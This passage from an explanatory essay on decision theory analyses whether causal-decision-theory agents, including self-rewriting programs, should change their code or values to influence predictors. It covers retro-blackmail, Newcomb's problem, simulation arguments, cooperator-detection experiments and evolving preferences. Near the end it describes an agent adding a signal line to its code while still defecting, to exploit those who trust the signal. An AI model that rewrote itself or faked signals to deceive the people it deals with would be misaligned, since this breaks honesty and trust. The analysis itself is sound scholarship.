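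The experimenter would have to make the assignments before the predictor read the agents. MacDermott and colleagues add that the predictor must not be able to foresee the assignments. If it could, its response might reflect what it knew about the experimenter's plans rather than what it had read in the agents.

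## Whether the reading comes before or after the change

CDT counts better treatment as a gain only if the change causes it, so the agent must also ask whether the predictor has already read it. Once the last reading is over, each signal s has a fixed probability P(s), whatever the agent now does to itself. Compared with leaving itself alone, a change is then worth

Σ P(s) × [u(s, successor's act) - u(s, unmodified agent's act)].

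In Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust game and blackmail, an unmodified CDT agent already chooses the best act however others treat it. No term in this sum can therefore be positive, so an agent that changes after the reading does at best as well as it would have done unchanged.

### The copied agent after the copying

Soares and Fallenstein's agent would rewrite itself before the copying so that it cooperates. In a fuller version of the case, each of the two agents can also rewrite itself between the copying and the game.

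Suppose the agent passes up the first chance. At the second, becoming a cooperator will affect only the agent that makes the change, so according to CDT that agent loses 1 by changing, whatever the other agent does. Both agents therefore decline and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had accepted.

The two agents run the same code in the same situation, so they will respond to the offer the same way. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still decline, because its own answer is only evidence of what the other agent will do.

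In a similar case, Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that a programmer who can rewrite only one of the two agents after the copying should make it defect. No one is making a matching decision for the other agent, whereas an agent that decides for itself knows that its copy is making the same decision.

### A blackmailer with the original code

An adversary can exploit an agent that reasons this way. In what Soares and Fallenstein call retro-blackmail, the researcher with the virus has a copy of the trading program's original source code. As before, he wants $100 million, the virus would cost him and the program $150 million each, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. After he gets the code but before he decides whether to release the virus, the program can rewrite itself to refuse payment. Both know all of this.

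The researcher sees only the original code. From it he predicts whether the program will use its chance to protect itself, and then how it would respond to the virus. If the code leads the program to protect itself, he predicts that it would refuse to pay, so he doesn't release the virus and the program loses nothing. If the code leads the program to decline the protection, he predicts that it would pay, so he releases the virus and the program loses $100 million.

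| Program's loss | Researcher releases the virus | Researcher doesn't release it |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepts the protection and refuses to pay | $150 million | Nothing |
| Program declines the protection and pays | $100 million | Nothing |

The program would rather be the kind that accepts, but CDT tells it to decline. Let d be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. The program can't alter the code he is studying, so it treats d as the same whether it accepts or declines. It expects to lose $150 million × d if it accepts the protection and $100 million × d if it declines, so accepting is worse by $50 million × d.

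A program that reasons like this would even pay to avoid being protected. Soares and Fallenstein say in a footnote that the price depends on how confident the program is that the instance the researcher is reasoning about will decline the protection. It can be certain of this without contradiction, because it is declining for the same reasons. The protection then looks like a loss of $50 million, and the program would pay $49 million to avoid it. It would then pay the researcher $100 million, losing $149 million in all.

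A defender of CDT can blame whoever wrote the original code. A designer who followed CDT and foresaw the researcher would have built a program that refuses, because the designer's choice causes what the researcher later reads. This is good advice for designers, but it comes too late for a program that has already been written.

The program's position improves if the researcher might also look at its present code. Let c be the probability that he does and relies on what he finds there, and suppose that otherwise he is sure to expect payment. The protection saves $100 million in the first case and costs $50 million in the second, so it is worth

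100c - 50(1 - c)

in millions of dollars, which is positive if c is more than 1/3. If the program could show him its new code before he decided, and he believed it, CDT would recommend both rewriting the code and showing it to him.

### The predictor who read the code before 7pm

Son-of-CDT takes both boxes when the Newcomb predictor read the agent's code before the agent rewrote itself. Yudkowsky defended this exception for earlier readings in an online discussion of an agent that can rewrite itself at 7pm.

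Another participant objected that the agent had no motive to make the exception, because a predictor who read the code at 6.59 would foresee the rewriting. Yudkowsky replied that a CDT agent considers only what its rewriting will cause, so it expects the exception to earn it $1,000.

The objector then realised that they had been imagining different choices. He had assumed that the agent picks a general procedure and leaves the particular decisions to its successor, while Yudkowsky let it control those decisions too. This can make a large difference to what the agent earns. Suppose it has only two options, to take one box in every Newcomb's problem or to take both in every one. Let f be the probability that it will meet a predictor who reads it after 7pm, and b the probability that it will meet one who read it earlier. By CDT's reckoning, taking one box throughout is worth

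999,000f - 1,000b

more than taking both, so the agent chooses it if f is more than b/999. The predictor at 6.59 foresees that choice and fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. An agent that can write exceptions gets $1,000 from the same predictor. It has no reason by CDT's standard to give up that power at 7pm, because doing so wouldn't change the earlier reading either.

### Changing before anyone looks

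A causal decision theorist can reply that an agent should change as early as possible. If it rewrites itself on its first day, almost everyone it later deals with will be reading the successor. This reply covers Newcomb predictors, first movers and blackmailers who examine the agent after the change, and copies made after it. Changing early works best when predictors rely on recent evidence, as an interviewer does.

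The reply is weaker for an agent whose original code survives. Soares and Fallenstein say that a CDT agent would decline the protection against retro-blackmail even if the offer came before the researcher had obtained the code. It matters which version he obtains. If he steals a backup of the first version next month, changing the working code today won't affect what he reads. Any number of blackmailers could also use the same backup, so even a few old readings leave the agent exposed if one of them is complete.

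CDT does recommend some ways for the program to protect itself. Suppose the researcher would certainly release the virus if he had the original code, but wouldn't dare release it without the code. Then deleting the only backup before he can steal it is worth $100 million.

A person can't delete the equivalent information. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) mention a Newcomb predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth, so any change the agent makes comes too late.

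### The agent may be the simulation

Another reply is that the agent may still be able to affect the prediction. The predictor might forecast the agent's choice by simulating the agent in detail. An agent choosing between the boxes then can't tell whether it is real or simulated, and if it is simulated, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. A CDT agent might therefore take one box without changing its decision procedure or values.

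In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Aaronson argued that a reliable predictor would have to simulate the whole person. Someone could base the choice on anything, such as whether the words passing through his mind have an odd number of letters in total. A predictor that could predict that choice could predict everything else about him, and Aaronson counts any such predictor as another copy of that person. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) repeats the argument and calls predicting the choice a "you-complete" problem.

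The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works through the calculation. If the agent is real, taking one box costs it $1,000 whatever its simulation did. If it is the simulation, taking one box gains the real agent $1,000,000 whatever the real agent does. With equal probabilities, and with the agent wanting the real one to get the money in either case, taking one box is better by

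0.5 × 1,000,000 - 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb’s problem* points out that even a small chance of being the simulation would be enough to favour taking one box, because the opaque box may hold 1,000 times as much as the clear one. In the standard problem, any probability above 1/1,001 is enough.

The same reasoning can change what CDT recommends in retro-blackmail. Suppose the researcher runs the original code up to the point where it gets the offer of protection, and the program can't tell whether it is in that run. Accepting saves the real program at least $100 million if it is in that run and costs at most $50 million if it isn't. At even odds, the expected gain from accepting is at least $25 million, and it is positive whenever the probability of being in the researcher's run is above 1/3.

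This argument applies better to programs than to people. Neal notes that a predictor could exactly copy an agent that runs on a digital computer and run the copy in the same artificial surroundings, whereas quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person. He doesn't conclude that an artificial agent should take one box, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

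He also concedes that this uncertainty may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, since the agent is no longer sure that its choice came after the predictor filled the boxes. If so, he thinks Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

### Whether the simulation would care

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks CDT gives the wrong answer in these cases and the simulation argument can't rescue it in general. One of his objections is that an agent may care only about itself. The predictor will presumably shut the simulation down as soon as it has chosen, so a selfish simulation has nothing to gain from either choice. The agent then only has reason to consider the case in which it is real, and if it is equally likely to be real or simulated, taking both boxes is better by $500 on average.

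Defenders of the argument assume that the simulation cares about the real agent. In a comment on his post, Aaronson assumed that even a simulated agent wants the real one to earn as much as possible. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same assumption and acknowledges that it may be the theory's weak point. Neal finds it bizarre that a simulation would have no sympathy for someone who thinks almost exactly as it does, and whom it may turn out to be. Carlsmith answers that this selfishness is coherent, and that criticising an agent's values doesn't show what CDT recommends to an agent that has them.

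Carlsmith is right about selfish agents, but many agents want something outside themselves. A program that wants to cure a disease has the same goal whether it is real or simulated, so it can use the argument unchanged. A selfish agent could start caring about the real agent's earnings before the predictor scans it. By its original values, it would want any simulation of it to have that concern, and a simulation made afterwards would inherit it. After the scan, a selfish agent that may be the simulation has no such reason to change.

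This difficulty is greater for the copied agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each wants a high payoff for itself. Not knowing whether it is the original or the copy gives an agent no reason to cooperate, since either one gets 1 more by defecting. If both cared only about the original's payoff, an agent's cooperation would lower that payoff by 1 if the agent was the original and raise it by 2 if the agent was the copy. At even odds, cooperating would be better by 0.5. So the argument can give the agents a reason to accept the change after the copying, but only if both care only about the original's payoff and can't tell which of them is the original.

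Carlsmith also describes twins who know which one they are because one has a blue hat and the other a red one. If the hats don't affect how they reason, their choices may still match almost perfectly. But neither twin doubts its identity, so the argument gives them no reason to cooperate.

### Predictions without simulations

A predictor may not need to simulate the agent. Carlsmith suggests that it could use the agent's genes or observe many similar people. Neal agrees that such methods can work, and imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians where a predictor with church membership lists, library records or bowling scores is right 80% of the time. A resident who rewrites himself after the prediction doesn't change those records, and they contain no copy of him making a choice. Neal says the resident should take both boxes.

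One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. The reader also joked that if the simulation argument became famous, a predictor could check whether someone knew and accepted it. Aaronson replied that a person could base his choice on any thought or memory he liked. But someone who could choose unpredictably might not do so. A researcher who recognises a program's code as ordinary CDT can work out, without running it, that it will pay a blackmailer.

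Cooper and colleagues consider whether an agent should think it might be the prediction even when nobody literally simulates it. Their suggested reason is that perhaps the agent should treat anything sure to act exactly as it does as an exact copy of itself. This uses the word "copy" very loosely. A note reading "takes both boxes" may match what the agent does, but an agent weighing its options can be sure that it isn't a note.

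They also ask how many problems can be redescribed as if they contained simulations. For example, one can model a Newcomb predictor who is right 75% of the time as tossing a coin, then filling the opaque box at random on heads and simulating the agent on tails. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should then assign a probability of 1/4 or 1/3 to being simulated, but CDT recommends taking one box on either figure if the agent cares about how much money the real agent gets.

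Cooper and colleagues extend this method to cases in which the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each act. The method can fail where that behaviour jumps, as it would if a predictor filled the box only for agents certain to take only that box. They find that in some such problems, no reasonable beliefs about being simulated will always make CDT compatible with the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

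Carlsmith's last objection is that doubts about being simulated aren't what persuade him to take one box. He imagines practising with toy money until it is obvious that taking one box yields a million and taking both yields a thousand. The exercise may explain why people find one-boxing attractive, but it doesn't affect what a CDT agent should do if it might be a simulation.

### More than one simulation

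A CDT agent that cares about the real one can still end up with only $1,000 if the predictor runs several simulations. Neal considers a predictor who runs three and goes by the majority. The agent has a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being simulated. If it is simulated, its choice makes a difference only when the other two simulations disagree. If each of the others takes one box with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 - p), and the agent's expected gain from taking one box is

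(3/4) × 2p(1 - p) × 1,000,000 - (1/4) × 1,000.

Neal finds that the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.9998, which earns eight cents more than always taking one. But if the agent is certain that all the others will take both boxes, p is 0 and taking one box is worse by $250, so CDT recommends taking both. If every instance starts with that belief, they all take both boxes and the belief proves correct. The real agent then finds the opaque box empty, even though every instance wanted it to get the million. A small doubt about the others is enough to change the recommendation, since taking one box becomes better once p is above roughly 1/6,000.

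## How accurate the reading must be

Even a predictor who reads the agent after the change may misjudge it. Such mistakes reduce the gain from changing, because the changed agent may not get the better treatment and an unchanged agent may get it anyway.

### Four thresholds

Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's act correctly with probability q, whichever act it is, and then acts on the forecast. In the trust game, a successor that repays gets 2 if the first mover forecasts correctly and 1 if he doesn't, because he then withholds his trust. It therefore expects 2q + (1 - q), or 1 + q. An unmodified agent gets 1 if he forecasts correctly and 3 if he mistakes it for a repayer, so it expects q + 3(1 - q), or 3 - 2q. The successor expects more than the unmodified agent when q is above 2/3.

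The same method gives a threshold for each of the other cases.

| Case | Expected payoff after the change | Expected payoff without it | The change pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1,000,000q | 1,001,000 - 1,000,000q | 0.5005 |
| Trust game | 1 + q | 3 - 2q | 2/3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a predictor who answers in kind | 2q | 3 - 2q | 3/4 |
| Blackmail | 9q - 9 | -q | 0.9 |

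The thresholds differ because a wrong forecast does more harm in some games than in others. Compared with the original agent, the successor gains when the forecast is correct and loses when it is wrong. To come out ahead on average, it needs the odds of a correct forecast, q/(1 - q), to exceed the loss divided by the gain. In the trust game it gains 1 from a correct forecast and loses 2 from a wrong one, so the odds must be better than 2 to 1. The Prisoner's Dilemma requires odds better than 3 to 1, because a predictor who wrongly expects defection defects in return and leaves the cooperator with 0, whereas a first mover who withholds trust still leaves the agent with 1.

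A blackmail victim who refuses saves 1 if the blackmailer foresees the refusal and loses 9 if not, so she gains by being the type who refuses only if the odds of being foreseen are better than 9 to 1. In Newcomb's problem, taking the second box adds only $1,000, while the predictor's decision to fill the other box adds $1,000,000, so an agent gains by being the type who takes one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss.

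These thresholds depend on the stakes. If the clear box held $500,000, Newcomb's problem would have the same threshold as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trading program would lose $150 million by refusing and $100 million by paying, so it gains from becoming a refuser if the researcher is right more than 60% of the time. The thresholds also leave out any losses the change causes in other situations. If an agent becomes caring to win trust and then gives away 0.5 in private acts of generosity, it gains only if the first mover is right more than 5/6 of the time.

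### When one mistake is likelier than the other

A single q assumes that the predictor is equally good at recognizing both kinds of agent. A lender who turns down almost everyone will rarely lend to a defaulter, but will misjudge most of the people who would have repaid. Let h be the chance that the predictor expects the rewarded act from an agent that will perform it, and f the chance that the predictor expects it from an agent that won't. The conditions are then:

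- Newcomb's problem: h - f > 0.001
- Trust game: h > 2f
- Prisoner's Dilemma: h - f > 1/2
- Blackmail: 1 - h < (1 - f)/9

The last condition means that the blackmailer must threaten refusers less than 1/9 as often as she threatens payers. Even if she threatens every payer, she must leave more than 8/9 of the refusers alone.

A predictor can have a good record and still give the agent no reason to change. Suppose 70% of people repay and a first mover trusts everyone. He is right 70% of the time, which is above 2/3, but he would also trust an agent that kept the money, so that agent would lose 1 by changing. With a suspicious first mover who trusts 30% of repayers and 10% of the others, the agent would gain by changing, but only 0.1.

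### Gauthier's translucent agents

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) applies this kind of calculation to a population. A straightforward maximizer does whatever serves it best at the time. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it takes to be like itself and defects against everyone else. Gauthier had developed the idea in an earlier article, which *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) summarizes. The article starts from Hobbes's reply in *Leviathan* to the "Foole", who thinks it can be reasonable to break an agreement when doing so benefits the person who breaks it.

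Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing but not with certainty. Translucency lies between transparency, where constrained maximizers would always recognize one another and straightforward maximizers could never exploit them, and opacity, where nobody could tell the two apart. In Koons's (1994) account of the argument, translucent people are more likely to pass for constrained maximizers if they really are, and those who pass get more chances to benefit from cooperation. Gauthier concludes that, in suitable circumstances, it is rational to adopt the constraint in one's decision-making. He also holds that the cooperative acts themselves are rational, which CDT denies.

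Suppose a player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate when they meet, and q′ the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained maximizer when they meet. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1/3.

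A constrained maximizer gains 1/3 over mutual defection when it meets another and they recognize each other, and loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximizer exploits it. Its expected payoff is

1/3 + rp/3 - (1 - r)q′/3.

A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 over mutual defection whenever it exploits someone, so it expects

1/3 + 2rq′/3.

The constrained disposition is better if rp - (1 - r)q′ > 2rq′, which simplifies to

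p/q′ > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, p must be more than three times q′, the same 3 to 1 ratio as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a predictor. When a straightforward maximizer exploits someone, the victim loses 1/3 and the exploiter gains 2/3. The loss and gain add up to 1, which is three times the 1/3 that each constrained maximizer gains from mutual recognition.

If only a tenth of the population are constrained, the ratio must be above 11, because a constrained maximizer then mostly meets agents that would exploit it. Even if nearly everyone is constrained, the ratio must be above 2. An agent that cooperates with everyone can't meet this condition, because it is as likely to cooperate with a straightforward maximizer as with a constrained one.

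Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, which this calculation leaves out. It could happen between two constrained maximizers if only one recognized the other. Suppose each constrained maximizer judges anyone it meets correctly with probability a, independently of how the other judges it. It then cooperates with its own kind with probability a and with straightforward maximizers with probability 1 - a. Cooperating costs the cooperator 1/3 and gives the other player 2/3, so the condition becomes

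a/(1 - a) > 1 + 1/r.

If constrained maximizers make up half the population, they must judge correctly more than 3/4 of the time. This threshold rises to about 0.92 if they make up a tenth of the population, and falls toward 2/3 as their share approaches 100%.

Franssen still finds the argument defective as an account of strategic choice. He suggests it may fit only a single actor who joins a population of people following simple rules. That case covers one agent deciding whether to change itself, provided its change doesn't lead the others to change their rules.

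### Whether people can tell who will cooperate

Frank's theory of the emotions requires people to be able to recognize a cooperator, and in 1993 he tested this with Gilovich and Regan. They put 99 students into groups of three strangers. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that a Prisoner's Dilemma would follow, and members could make unenforceable promises. Each student then chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two and predicted what they would do. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0, the same numbers as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. The 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

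Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two replications, one by Brosig and one by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt, and three new studies. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that he predicts it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means players tell the two apart no better than chance. Across the six studies the ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

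If a predictor is equally accurate for cooperators and defectors, this ratio equals the square of q/(1 - q). The combined result then corresponds to a q of about 0.60, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.65. The whole interval is above the threshold for Newcomb's problem and below the thresholds for the trust game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and blackmail.

The players predicted cooperation too often, so they weren't equally accurate about cooperators and defectors, but this bias doesn't bring them closer to the thresholds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap between h and f must exceed 1/2, which requires an odds ratio above 9. In the trust game, a first mover with an odds ratio of 2.19 could meet the condition only by trusting fewer than about 16% of the people who would repay, but these players tended to expect too much cooperation.

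The estimate of 0.60 may be a little low because Sparks and colleagues left out players who had promised to defect, whose partners had correctly predicted defection in every known case. Results also varied a good deal across the six studies. Players in the study with the largest groups showed no ability to predict, which fits the original experimenters' suggestion that people judge better in smaller groups.

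In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students talked in groups of three strangers for ten minutes, without knowing that a game would follow. Each student then chose, for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or cooperate by transferring it, doubled, and afterwards guessed how those two had treated them. Students cooperated in 136 of the 206 choices (66%). They guessed 109 of the choices correctly, about as many as the 108.1 expected by chance. The counts imply that they expected cooperation from about 58% of those who cooperated and 57% of those who defected, so the gap between h and f was about 0.01.

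People who watched the conversations on video did little better. Viewers who learned of the game only afterwards got 228 of 409 guesses right, against 210.4 expected by chance, a difference just short of statistical significance. Viewers who knew about the game beforehand got 213 of 411 right, against 206.6 expected by chance.

The table converts each result to q, the accuracy of a predictor that reads both kinds of player equally well. The threshold in each row depends on that study's payoffs, which is why it rises to 0.84 in two studies.

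| Study | People | Knew of the game before talking | Equivalent q | Threshold | What the guesses detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 99 | Yes | Above 0.5 | 0.75 | Acts |
| Brosig | 143 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.75 | Acts |
| Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt | 158 | Yes | Above 0.5 | 0.75 | Acts |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | Yes | 0.49 | 0.75 | Neither acts nor values |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.84 | Acts |
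| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.84 | Acts |
| Manson and colleagues | 105 | No | 0.50 | 0.75 | Neither acts nor values |

The percentage of correct guesses would be misleading here. In study 1, players who already knew each other were right 70% of the time, but cooperation was so common that they would have been right 74.5% of the time by chance.

In an earlier partner-choice experiment, reported in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, people rejected intending cooperators as partners more often than intending defectors. In that setting h is lower than f, so an agent that became a cooperator would be treated worse and would also give up the gains from defecting.

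More recent studies have tested how little a judge needs to see to predict a person's acts. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, filmed students just before they played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked raters around the world to guess their choices from videos, photographs, a gender label or nothing at all. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024) tested still images of players' faces and describe the role of facial cues as "limited and nuanced". Beating chance in such a test would be enough for Newcomb's problem, but not for the other three cases.

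### Why beating chance may not be enough

Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, accept that people predict each other's choices better than chance after making promises face to face, but report that selfish players in the laboratory still earn more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect others to. With a q of 0.60, the same would happen in the table's Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperator would expect 1.2 and a defector 1.8.

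Frank replied to Fehr and Fischbacher in the same journal issue with *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005). He recalls a standard he had set himself, that a theory may add tastes beyond self-interest only if they plausibly don't hamper people in the competition for resources. Fehr and Fischbacher's earnings data suggest that a taste for cooperation fails this test in the games they studied. It might still pass where people can refuse to deal with someone they distrust, since a cooperator who is turned away at least loses nothing to a defector. Sparks and colleagues didn't let their players refuse a game.

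The thresholds also assume that people act on their forecasts. In the small-talk experiment, students did so in 87% of cases, cooperating with those they guessed would cooperate and defecting against those they guessed would defect. If a predictor in the Prisoner's Dilemma follows the forecast only 87% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.84. But the students chose before they guessed, and Manson and colleagues suggest that they may have adjusted their guesses to fit their choices.

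### What the players were reading

None of these experiments clearly shows that people can detect values. That would require a measure of how much each player cared about the others, independent of how that player acted. Manson and colleagues came closest, with a questionnaire on callous and manipulative traits. When they held the students' own choices constant, students expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on these traits. Video viewers who knew about the game correctly expected such people to defect against anyone who had often interrupted them, but the viewers' guesses were no better than chance overall.

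The successful predictions are evidence that people can forecast acts, which they might do in several ways. Players who knew about the game could judge whether a promise was sincere. Manson and colleagues call this "liar-detection" and distinguish it from recognizing a defector who has said nothing about the game. Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt found that people who smiled while promising to cooperate were more likely to cooperate than people who showed contempt.

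Fehr and Fischbacher suggest that conditional cooperation makes choices predictable. If so, a player who has convinced her partner that she will cooperate may correctly expect cooperation in return without learning anything about the partner's character.

A self-modifying agent could try to make itself easier to read than these students were. Suppose a first mover trusts 60% of those who would repay and 40% of those who wouldn't. The agent then loses 0.2 by becoming a repayer. If it can also show the first mover how it will act, raising its chance of being trusted to 90%, it gains 0.1 instead, even though the first mover is no better at judging anyone else.

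## What happens when predictors respond strategically and can change too

A predictor with his own interests will reward a type of agent only if doing so benefits him. If he is selfish and follows CDT, he uses his forecast to choose the act that will benefit him most. A visible change in the agent's decision procedure or values then helps the agent only if it changes which act the predictor chooses.

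### When a selfish predictor has no use for the forecast

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish opponent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the agent does. If he follows CDT, he therefore defects regardless of what he learns about the agent, so an agent that visibly turns itself into a cooperator lowers its own payoff from 1 to 0. The agent gains from this change only against an opponent who cooperates in return.

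Newcomb's problem works the same way if the predictor has to pay the million himself. A selfish predictor would leave the opaque box empty for everybody, so an agent that had learned to take only that box would get nothing. The standard version specifies the rule the predictor follows but gives him no motive for following it.

The trust game is different because the first mover needs the forecast. He gets 1 if he withholds trust. If he trusts the agent, he gets 2 if it repays and 0 if it doesn't, so he trusts it when he thinks the probability of repayment is above 1/2. A blackmailer who gains 1 from a target who pays and loses 4 by exposing one who refuses also needs the forecast. She makes the threat only if she thinks the probability of payment is above 4/5.

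| Case | Selfish predictor's reply to the original agent | Reply after the visible change | Agent's payoff before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defects | Defects | 1, then 0 |
| Newcomb's problem with the predictor's own money | Leaves the box empty | Leaves the box empty | $1,000, then nothing |
| Trust game | Withholds trust | Trusts | 1, then 2 |
| Blackmail | Threatens | Leaves the victim alone | -1, then 0 |

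The agent can also exploit a selfish first mover in a way that it could not exploit a fixed rule. If he can read the agent's probability of repaying, that probability need only be slightly above one half for him to trust it. An agent that repays with probability 0.51 expects 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49, more than the 2 it would get by always repaying. The first mover still trusts it, because he expects 1.02 from trusting and would get 1 otherwise. He would do better if he had visibly committed, before the agent changed, to trusting only those who always repay, so each side would prefer that the other adapt to it.

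### Values that others can see

Economists have studied what happens to people's values when others can see those values and respond in their own interest. In their models, such as Güth and colleagues' trust game, people act on their preferences, but the types that earn higher actual payoffs spread.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models people who are matched at random to play a two-person game, and varies how well they can see each other's preferences. If preferences are visible, any stable outcome must be efficient. If they are hidden, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the actual payoffs, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only his own act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

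The right kind of guilt can benefit agents when others can see it. Suppose an agent loses 1.5 in utility whenever it exploits a cooperator, but feels no guilt about defecting against a defector. It values exploitation at 3 - 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation. Against a visibly selfish opponent it expects defection, so it defects too and gets 1. When two such agents meet and recognise each other, both can cooperate and get 2. These agents never do worse than selfish players and do better when two of them meet, so a population of selfish defectors can't be stable once guilt is visible. An agent that instead gave the other player's payoff a weight of 0.6 would cooperate even with the selfish opponent, and get 0.

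A single agent may not gain from guilt. The first guilty agent in a selfish population still gets 1, because it has nobody to cooperate with. Two agents who can see each other's guilt can trust each other, but they may still both defect, since each prefers defecting if it expects the other to defect.

### Why a small distortion usually pays

In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove the much more general result that in almost every game of a certain class, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some degree of the distortion raises his actual payoff. The distortion might be altruism or spite, for example, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the two will help.

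The distortion affects the player directly, by changing what he does, and indirectly, by changing what his opponent does. A player who is already making his best reply loses almost nothing by moving slightly away from it, because his payoff is flat at its peak. But his payoff is generally not flat with respect to his opponent's action, so even a slight change in what the opponent does can matter more.

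One of their examples can be read as a contest between two firms. Each firm earns its output multiplied by a margin, which is 10 minus its own output minus half its rival's. (They leave the 10 and the half as variables.) If both firms judge their margins correctly, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one firm overestimates its margin by some amount, and its rival sees this.

| Overestimate | Firm's actual earnings if the rival sees it | Earnings if the rival doesn't and still produces 4 |
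|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.000 | 16.000 |
| 0.1 | 16.024 | 15.998 |
| 0.5 | 16.071 | 15.938 |
| 2 | 15.538 | 15.000 |

The overconfident firm produces more, and its rival, who knows this, produces a little less. With an overestimate of 0.1, the firm gains about ten times what it would have lost if the rival hadn't noticed its overconfidence. An overestimate of 2 is too large to benefit the firm.

Only one firm has changed in that table. Heifetz and colleagues report that if both kinds of player evolve, the overestimates converge on a value that is about 0.53 for these numbers. Each firm then earns about 15.5. So either firm gains if it alone changes, but if both change, both earn less than if neither had. A causal decision theorist who expects the rival to change anyway still has reason to change too, because holding back wouldn't stop the rival.

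The theorem assumes that players see each other's preferences perfectly. In this example, distortions also survive when players see those preferences with bounded random error. Heifetz and colleagues couldn't extend that result to games in general. They also note that in several other models, undistorted preferences are stable when nobody can see preferences at all.

The proof also assumes that acts vary continuously, as output does, and this assumption matters more for the four cases here. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that gives the other player's payoff a weight of 0.1 defects exactly as before, so its opponent has nothing to respond to. The agent's choice changes only once the weight passes 1/2, and cooperating then lowers its own payoff by a full 1. A result that holds for "almost every game" therefore gives no assurance to an agent about to play one of these.

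### How mimics wear out a signal

If a visible feature earns good treatment, others have reason to acquire the feature without the behaviour it signals. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, introduced a mutant that carries a signal that doesn't lower its payoff and looks for the same signal in everyone it meets, which he called the secret handshake. In a population of defectors, the mutants cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. They get 2 when they meet each other and 1 otherwise, while defectors always get 1, so the mutants spread.

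Then a second mutant appears that gives the handshake and always defects. If a share h of the population are honest handshakers and the rest are mimics, an honest one expects a payoff of 2h and a mimic expects 3h + (1 - h), or 1 + 2h. The mimic is ahead by 1 at every value of h. Robson concludes that in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the better outcome can arise but can't last.

Cooperation can return after mimics have ruined it. In Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), a new group with a different handshake can then invade, and play cycles between cooperation and defection. Giving the signal lowers a player's payoff in their model. They found that cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutations become vanishingly rare, but in the abstract published in 2001 under the same title, they claim only "a positive fraction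 of the time". Their simulations with more frequent mutations sometimes produced long periods of cooperation, especially where mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection.

An agent that can rewrite itself can adopt the handshake without waiting for a mutation. If the handshake is a line of code that doesn't affect the agent's later acts, CDT recommends adding the line and defecting. Every other self-modifying agent can do the same, so this kind of signal may become useless to strategic predictors almost as soon as they start rewarding it.

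A first mover in the trust game can protect himself by checking agents before he trusts them. Suppose a share m of the agents that look trustworthy are mimics who will keep the money. If he trusts them all, he expects 2(1 - m), so he stops trusting them if m rises above 1/2. If he can pay 0.1 to find out how a particular agent will act, he can keep his 1 when he meets a mimic, and he expects 2(1 - m) + m - 0.1. This is better than trusting everyone when m is above 0.1.

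When fewer than a tenth of these agents are mimics, first movers don't check, and a mimic gets 3 where an honest agent gets 2. Above a tenth, first movers check and a mimic gets 1. The share of mimics should therefore stay around a tenth, with first movers checking about half the time, so that mimics and honest agents get the same payoff on average. The signal is then less reliable but still useful, and an agent that becomes honest still gets 2. If checking reduced the first mover's payoff by more than 0.5, it would never be the first mover's best option, and mimicry would destroy the trust altogether.

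### Programs that cooperate with their own copies

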